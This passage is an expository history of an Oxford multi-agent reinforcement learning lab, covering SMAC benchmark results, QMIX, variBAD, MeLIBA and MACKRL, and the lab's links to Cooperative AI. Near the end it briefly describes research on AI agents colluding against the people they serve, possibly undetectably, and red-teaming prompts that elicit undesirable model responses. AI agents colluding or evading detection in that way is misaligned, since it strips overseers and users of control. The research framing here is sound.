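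A unit sees the position, type, health and shield of other units only within a distance of 9. It can shoot only within a distance of 6, so it has to move before it can attack some of the enemies it sees. It can't tell a dead teammate from one that is out of sight. By default the team earns points for damage, plus 10 for each kill and 200 for winning, all scaled so that a perfect game is worth about 20. The main measure of performance, however, is the share of battles won.

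The 14 maps are of three kinds. Symmetric battles have two identical armies, while asymmetric ones give the enemy extra units. "Micro-trick" maps require a particular tactic. On the map called corridor, six zealots (close-range fighters) have to block a narrow passage against 24 zerglings, and on another map three stalkers (ranged units) have to keep retreating from five zealots while shooting at them.

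The table gives the first results as percentages of battles won. The last column shows the results for a simple rule that has the whole team attack the nearest enemy. The averages are calculated from the 14 published scores.

| Map | Independent Q-learning | COMA | VDN | QMIX | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 stalkers and 3 zealots against the same | 75 | 43 | 97 | 99 | 90 |
| 5 marines against 6 | 49 | 1 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
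| 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 45 | 0 | 91 | 87 | 0 |
| Mixed team of 10 against 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 69 | 0 |
| Corridor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average of all 14 maps | 31 | 18 | 53 | 65 | 19 |

QMIX was clearly the best method overall, although much of its lead over VDN came from a few hard maps. COMA did slightly worse on average than the simple rule. The original QMIX experiments help to explain the lead. On maps with several unit types, QMIX did well only with both the full state and a nonlinear mixing function. There it learned to use its zealots as a shield while the stalkers fired from behind them, whereas VDN did not learn to position its units.

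The group also released PyMARL, a software package that implements these algorithms. In *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues credited SMAC and PyMARL with part of the field's move away from simple grid worlds. More than 600 works had cited SMAC by the time its successor appeared.

### Independent learners and blind policies

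The first serious challenge to this view came from inside the lab. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) tested IPPO, which trains each agent as an independent learner, with no estimate of the team's joint value and no access to the full state. It uses proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that limits how much a policy can change in one update. IPPO beat QMIX on three of the hardest maps, winning 80% of games on corridor, 60% with six hydralisks against eight zealots, and 90% on a map where the enemy had one extra zealot. In the first SMAC results, none of the methods tested had won more than 3% on any of these maps.

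IPPO's agents shared their network parameters, so they were less independent than the name suggests, and the researchers adjusted some settings for each map. Even so, the result raises doubts about value factorisation. When Schroeder de Witt and colleagues removed the limit on policy changes, performance collapsed, and slower learning did not restore it. They suspected that the limit keeps each agent's learning from disrupting the others'. They also suggested that SMAC rarely contains the trap in the three-by-three game, where a good joint action looks bad because partial attempts at it are heavily penalised. They thought this might be because a long battle lets agents coordinate one after another instead of all at once. If so, researchers were testing solutions to this problem on a benchmark where it rarely arose.

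*SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022), whose authors included Samvelyan, Foerster and Whiteson, reported a different weakness. Many battles were so predictable that a team could win them by memorising moves. The researchers trained agents that knew only which unit they controlled and how many steps had passed, so the agents could learn only a fixed script. They failed to learn a good policy at all on only four of the 14 maps, and on four others they did as well as agents that could see normally. The time step alone was also enough to predict QMIX's estimate of the team's value to within 5 to 10% for most of a battle.

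The blind agents failed on four maps, including the three on which IPPO had clearly beaten QMIX. Memorised scripts therefore can't explain the independent learners' success on those three maps, and the two criticisms of SMAC are largely separate.

SMACv2 makes three main changes. It draws each team's unit types at random, randomises the starting positions (in some battles the enemy surrounds the team), and gives each unit type its true sight and attack range. Blind agents failed on every SMACv2 map. After 10 million training steps, other agents won roughly half their battles on maps with equal teams and very few with 20 units against 23. QMIX generally did better than MAPPO, a relative of IPPO whose critic sees the full state. MAPPO and IPPO did about equally well, so seeing the full state seemed to help that family of methods little.

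An optional challenge hides information that the agents would need to share. In its recommended setting, only the first agent to spot an enemy can see it for the rest of the battle. QMIX and MAPPO had low win rates in this setting, although they came close to solving some of the same battles when all the agents could see the enemies.

### QMIX and SMAC in 2025 and 2026

QMIX remains a standard baseline and a starting point for new methods. *QSIM* (2026) corrects QMIX's overestimation of values and reports higher and steadier win rates on SMAC. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) removes the monotonicity constraint altogether. QMIX also appears in work on language models. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026), a study of how teams of language-model agents should communicate, covers it as background.

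QMIX's good results on SMAC are weaker evidence about coordination in general than they once seemed. In Tao and colleagues' tests, QMIX was among the best methods on three SMAC maps, while Weighted QMIX was among the best on only one. They explain that one unit's action in a single step rarely changes the outcome of a battle much, so SMAC's payoffs are nearly monotonic and suit QMIX's assumption. In their games with heavy penalties for failed coordination, QMIX earned almost no reward. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) similarly found that many algorithms known for leading results on SMAC and a football benchmark may do worse than standard baselines on other fully cooperative tasks.

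Researchers still use SMAC but no longer treat it as sufficient. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, warns that methods can overfit to its fixed maps. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) extends the SMACv2 paper's criticism to other cooperative benchmarks. SMACv2 does not vary the enemy's behaviour, but *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this by changing how the opponent fights while keeping the battle fixed.

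SMAC did better than one might expect in the most detailed recent audit, *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026). It examined 37 scenarios from several benchmarks, including 12 SMAC-style battles in a version called SMAX. Memory of earlier observations improved results in all 12 battles, but in only 16 of the 37 scenarios overall. The audit also tested whether one agent's private information helped to predict a teammate's actions, as it should if agents depend on what others see. It did on six of the nine older maps and two of the three newer ones, the same proportion. Tessera and colleagues concluded that the redesign may not have increased this dependence as intended. Three newer maps are too few to be sure, and the measurements show what two algorithms learned, not what the maps require.

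### Later careers

All three researchers went on to work mainly on other subjects.

At Microsoft Research, Rashid worked on game-playing agents. *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* (2023), which he co-wrote there, is about getting agents to act as people do, including in a video game. The paper is not about cooperation, though such agents could be useful teammates.

Samvelyan listed the Russian-Armenian University as his affiliation on the QMIX and SMAC papers, and University College London and Meta AI on SMACv2. He later moved to Google DeepMind. His best-known later project, Rainbow Teaming, automatically searches for varied prompts that make a language model produce undesirable responses. It is research on safety rather than on cooperation between agents.

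Farquhar had moved to Google DeepMind by 2020, according to a footnote in the Weighted QMIX paper. He is the second author of DeepMind's *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, published in *Nature* in 2025, and Zintgraf is also a co-author. Researchers normally design the rule an agent uses to learn from experience. The DeepMind team instead had a computer discover such a rule from the experience of many agents in many environments, and the discovered rule beat hand-designed ones on a standard set of Atari games. The agents did not work as a team, so this too is general reinforcement learning. One or more of the three may have left these posts by the end of 2026.

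## Zintgraf, Schroeder de Witt and the lab's path into Cooperative AI

QMIX trains a whole team together, so no agent has to work out what kind of partner it has. Zintgraf and Schroeder de Witt worked on what an agent can know about others. Zintgraf studied how an agent should act before it knows who it is dealing with, while Schroeder de Witt studied how teammates can coordinate using facts they can each be sure the others also know. Both subjects belong to "understanding", one of the four capabilities in the Cooperative AI programme.

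### variBAD: acting on a belief about the task

Zintgraf started with a single agent facing an unknown task. In *VariBAD*, Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) placed an agent in the corner of a five-by-five grid to look for a hidden goal. The agent earns 1 point for each step on the goal and loses 0.1 for each step elsewhere. After 15 steps it returns to the corner, but the goal stays in place, so what it learns on one attempt helps on the next.

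A sensible agent would keep a belief about where the goal is. If 20 cells are possible, each starts with a probability of 1/20, and once the agent has found four of them empty, each of the others has 1/16. A common shortcut, posterior sampling, picks one possible cell at random, takes the shortest route there and picks again if the cell is empty. This wastes steps because the agent often crosses ground it has already searched. The best policy, called Bayes-optimal, searches the possible cells systematically and gathers information only when doing so is likely to increase the total reward in the time left. Calculating that policy is infeasible in all but tiny tasks because it requires planning for every belief the agent might form.

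variBAD approximates it through practice on many tasks of the same family. It uses three neural networks:

- The encoder reads the agent's experience so far and outputs a mean and a variance for a few numbers, m, that stand for the task. The variance expresses how unsure the agent is.
- The decoder uses m to predict the states and rewards of the whole run, including the part that has not happened yet.
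- The policy chooses actions from the current state together with the mean and the variance.

At each step t, the encoder and decoder learn to increase

E[log p(τ | m)] − KL(qₜ ‖ qₜ₋₁)

Here qₜ is the belief about m after t steps, τ is the full run of states and rewards, and E is an average over values of m drawn from that belief. The first term is higher when the decoder predicts the run well. The second measures how far the belief has moved since the previous step, and penalizes the agent for changing its belief more than the evidence requires.

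Because the policy receives the variance as well as the mean, it can search while the belief is spread out and head for the goal once the belief is narrow. After training, the agent no longer needs the decoder and its networks stop changing, so it adapts to a new task only by updating its belief.

On the grid, variBAD performed as well from the third attempt as an agent that was given the goal's location. The Bayes-optimal policy reached that level on the second attempt, and posterior sampling needed six attempts. variBAD also adapted within a single attempt on simulated walking robots, for example when the robot was not told whether to run forwards or backwards. The main limit is that new tasks have to resemble the training tasks. Zintgraf and colleagues expected that otherwise the belief updates would be wrong and the policy would be unable to use the resulting beliefs properly.

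### From unknown tasks to unknown partners

The same idea works when the unknown is another agent. *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) applies it this way in a method called MeLIBA. Zintgraf did the work during an internship at Microsoft Research in Cambridge. Three of her four co-authors were at Microsoft and the fourth was Whiteson, so the lab deserves only part of the credit.

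MeLIBA's decoder predicts the other agent's future actions instead of the task's rewards. MeLIBA also splits its belief about that agent into a "character", which stays fixed for the whole game, and a "mental state", which can change at every step, for instance as the agent counts how often its partner has cooperated.

One test was a 13-round game of Chicken. Each player gets 1 if both swerve and −1 if neither does. If only one swerves, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. The opponent was one of three simple programs, which swerved only after the agent had swerved one, two or three times in a row, depending on the program. The agent learned to keep swerving until the opponent swerved too, which showed which of the three it was facing. From then on it swerved just often enough to make the opponent swerve, and drove straight in that round to get the 8.

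With the payoffs used, this is closer to taking turns, though Zintgraf and colleagues call it exploiting the opponent. Against the quickest program, the players alternate between scoring 8 and 0 and average 4 points each, whereas constant swerving would give them 1 each. Against the slowest, the agent averages 2 and its opponent averages 6. The agent was maximising only its own score, so the benefit to the opponent is an unintended result of the payoffs.

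The other main test, Treasure Hunt, was cooperative. Two agents collected coloured coins and took them to matching banks. The partner was again one of three programs. Two collected only one colour each, and the third alternated. The learner did best if it worked out which coins its partner was collecting and went for the others. MeLIBA scored about 10. A network with memory but no explicit belief about its partner scored 7.7, and a policy that could not adapt scored 1.3.

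The results support using explicit beliefs about partners, but less strongly than the Treasure Hunt scores suggest. In Chicken, the network with memory learned the best strategy, as MeLIBA did. A version of MeLIBA without the "mental state" failed in Chicken but did as well as the full version in Treasure Hunt. The other half of the design helped in Treasure Hunt but made little difference in Chicken.

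MeLIBA also needs training on the kinds of agent it will meet. These agents can adapt within a game but forget everything between games. Zintgraf and colleagues left agents that keep learning from game to game for future work, while LOLA and M-FOS deal with them directly. The 2026 Google experiments produced a similar skill by training on varied opponents, without a separate network for beliefs.

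Zintgraf later co-wrote DeepMind's 2025 *Nature* paper on discovering learning rules, as Farquhar did.

### Coordinating on what everyone can see

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose two soldiers in a StarCraft battle both see a wounded enemy that they can kill only together. If the first isn't sure that the second sees it, attacking is risky. Even if each is sure that the other sees it, the second may hold back because it doubts that the first is sure.

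In *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Schroeder de Witt, Foerster and colleagues used common knowledge that agents can establish without sending messages. They assumed that every agent reliably sees everything within a certain distance, and that all agents know this distance. If two agents can see each other, each can work out which objects are in range of both. Both arrive at the same list, and each knows that the other has. A third agent that watches the pair from outside their sight shares no common knowledge with them, however much it sees.

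Two agents that apply the same rule to the same list will reach the same plan. They can therefore carry out a joint action, such as both attacking the weakest enemy on the list, although each decides alone. But to do so they have to ignore anything that only one of them can see, which may include a better target. The method, known as MACKRL, therefore lets the agents choose how closely to coordinate:

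1. A selector divides the team into pairs, using only what the whole team commonly knows.
2. A controller for each pair either picks a joint action, using the pair's common knowledge, or leaves the decision to the individuals.
3. If it leaves the decision to them, each agent chooses its own action from everything it has observed.

Each agent can compute its own part of this without communicating with the others. The method can't help the crate robots, because neither robot's camera covers the other's end, so they share no common knowledge about what is blocked.

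On three SMAC maps, MACKRL learned faster than COMA and QMIX and ended with win rates similar to QMIX's. QMIX already won almost every battle on at least one of these maps, which left little room for improvement there. A more telling comparison is with a method that had the same kind of central critic and, where applicable, the same settings, but did not use common knowledge. MACKRL learned faster than that method on all three maps and finished with higher win rates.

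The number of possible pairings grows very quickly with the size of the team. A team of 11 can form 10,395 different sets of pairs (with one agent left over), so Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also tried a version that considers only a random selection of them, and it performed almost as well. Noisy sensors are a deeper problem, because agents that may have misperceived something can't strictly have common knowledge of it. When the researchers tested this, performance fell only gradually as noise increased, but the test was a one-step game for two agents, so it is weak evidence of how the method would perform in the self-driving cars and drones they hoped to use it for.

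### Schroeder de Witt and multi-agent security

Schroeder de Witt stayed at Oxford and now runs his own group, the Oxford Witt Lab, in the engineering department. According to his University of Oxford staff profile, he has won over £3.5 million in funding as sole principal investigator. The profile also lists fellowships from the Royal Academy of Engineering and Schmidt's AI2050 programme, and an upcoming one from EPSRC, the British funding council for engineering and physical sciences.

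His main subject is multi-agent security, the study of risks that arise when AI systems interact. His doctoral work aimed to make agents cooperate, but agents that cooperate well might also do so against the people they are supposed to serve. His group studies how far anyone could detect such behaviour. It argues that some threats are undetectable, in practice or even in theory, so designers should build security into a system from the start rather than rely on catching problems later. The group also develops tests for systems in which many agents, or agents and people, act together.

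According to the profile, he "recently defined" the field. That may be true of its name and framework, but the worry behind it is older. In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues listed collusion among the possible harms of Cooperative AI, and pointed to work in law and economics on whether pricing software could help firms collude without explicit communication. They still expected broad gains in cooperative skill to do more good than harm, partly because gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone makes them, while gains in cooperation add up. They presented this as a hypothesis to investigate, and multi-agent security is partly a study of the cases where it might fail.

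### What the founders cited

Cooperative AI's founding paper, by Dafoe and colleagues, cites five papers that Whiteson co-wrote, all under two of the four capabilities it discusses.

Dafoe and colleagues cite the common-knowledge paper in their section on understanding, as a sign that attention to the subject had been productive. The other four papers appear in the section on communication. The 2016 paper on learned communication is an example of machines building a shared code from nothing. The Bayesian Action Decoder, a 2018 method by Foerster, Whiteson and others, appears in a passage on games such as Hanabi, where a player's moves also carry information. The section also discusses teaching, where a teacher can't tell how well a lesson went until the student has learned something. It lists LOLA and its successor, Stable Opponent Shaping, among early ways of dealing with that delay.

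These are brief mentions in a paper with several hundred references, and only the common-knowledge paper gets its own sentence. Foerster co-wrote all five, and Dafoe and colleagues also cite three papers he wrote without Whiteson, including Other-Play. This evidence suggests that the lab influenced the programme mainly through one student, Foerster, and partly through work he did elsewhere, such as LOLA.

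QMIX, COMA, SMAC and variBAD do not appear in the references. The first three were probably left out because of the kind of problem they address. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "vertical" coordination, between a person and the machine that serves them, from "horizontal" coordination, between several parties whose separate wishes all count, and they treat horizontal problems as central to the field. A StarCraft team has one designer and one goal, so there are no separate wishes to weigh.

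The founders also valued shared-goal research. They compared citation patterns and found that 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on games of pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics. They concluded that reinforcement learning had neglected both mixed motives and common interest. By that standard, QMIX and SMAC were moving the field in a direction the founders welcomed, though not as far as they wanted.

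The lab contributed little on commitment and institutions. Dafoe and colleagues discuss commitment mainly in terms of reputation, contracts, delegation to a trusted third party and secure hardware. Their discussion of institutions covers social norms, voting, auctions and the division of resources. They cite no work by Whiteson on either topic. LOLA is arguably relevant to commitment, because its agents learn tit-for-tat and the paper lists repeated play as one way to make a promise credible. However, a LOLA agent cannot bind itself to cooperate, and does so only as long as cooperation benefits it.

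The authors' affiliations also suggest that the work came from outside the lab. All seven of Dafoe's co-authors listed DeepMind, and none of the eight authors listed Whiteson's group. They traced their subject through decades of earlier research, including a 1997 paper in which Sarit Kraus argued for studying mixed motives, 18 years before Whiteson came to Oxford. But Edward Hughes, the second author, had worked with Foerster and Whiteson on the Bayesian Action Decoder two years earlier.

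### People and money since 2020

The personal ties grew closer after the founding paper, again mostly through Foerster. He and Hughes helped organise the second NeurIPS workshop on Cooperative AI in 2021. In February 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in the field, published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a long report by several dozen researchers, including Foerster and Schroeder de Witt. Their participation in the report is better evidence of a connection than the 2020 citations, because both men were helping to describe the field's problems and not just supplying examples. But by then neither was working in Whiteson's lab.

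Chandler Smith, a younger researcher, links the lab to the Cooperative AI Foundation through Schroeder de Witt, who reportedly supervises Smith at Oxford. The Foundation's November 2026 seminar listing gives Smith's affiliations as the University of Oxford, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Foundation itself. Smith's talk that month, with Qi Guo, was about how well AI agents can persuade, deceive and coerce one another, and an April talk by another speaker was about auditing collusion. The Foundation's interests therefore now overlap a good deal with multi-agent security.

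None of the six researchers is listed as a speaker in the Cooperative AI Foundation's seminars for early 2022 or from June 2025 onwards. Hughes and Joel Leibo, who co-wrote the 2020 paper at DeepMind, spoke in 2022, and their DeepMind co-author Thore Graepel has since become a trustee of the Foundation. DeepMind's link to the Foundation looks stronger than the lab's, but the seminar list has a three-year gap, so it is weak evidence about who didn't speak.

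The largest recent sum is up to $10 million, from a funding call that Google DeepMind announced on 11 June 2026. The other funders are the Foundation, Schmidt Sciences (whose AI2050 programme supports Schroeder de Witt) and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, with support from Google.org. They say the call is needed because millions of agents from different organisations will soon interact, while most safety tests still cover one model at a time. Applications closed on 8 August, and the funders expected to announce the awards in the autumn.

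The announcement does not mention Whiteson, so his reported move to DeepMind is no reason to connect him with the money.

The call has four priorities, and the lab's former members have worked on problems close to some of them. Realistic test environments continue what SMAC attempted, but for markets and workflows instead of battles. Oversight of large groups of agents is close to Schroeder de Witt's current work. Another priority is the science of agent networks, meaning how groups of agents acquire new abilities or become unstable. The last is infrastructure for identity, reputation and commitment between agents, which falls largely under the two capabilities for which the 2020 paper cited nothing by Whiteson.
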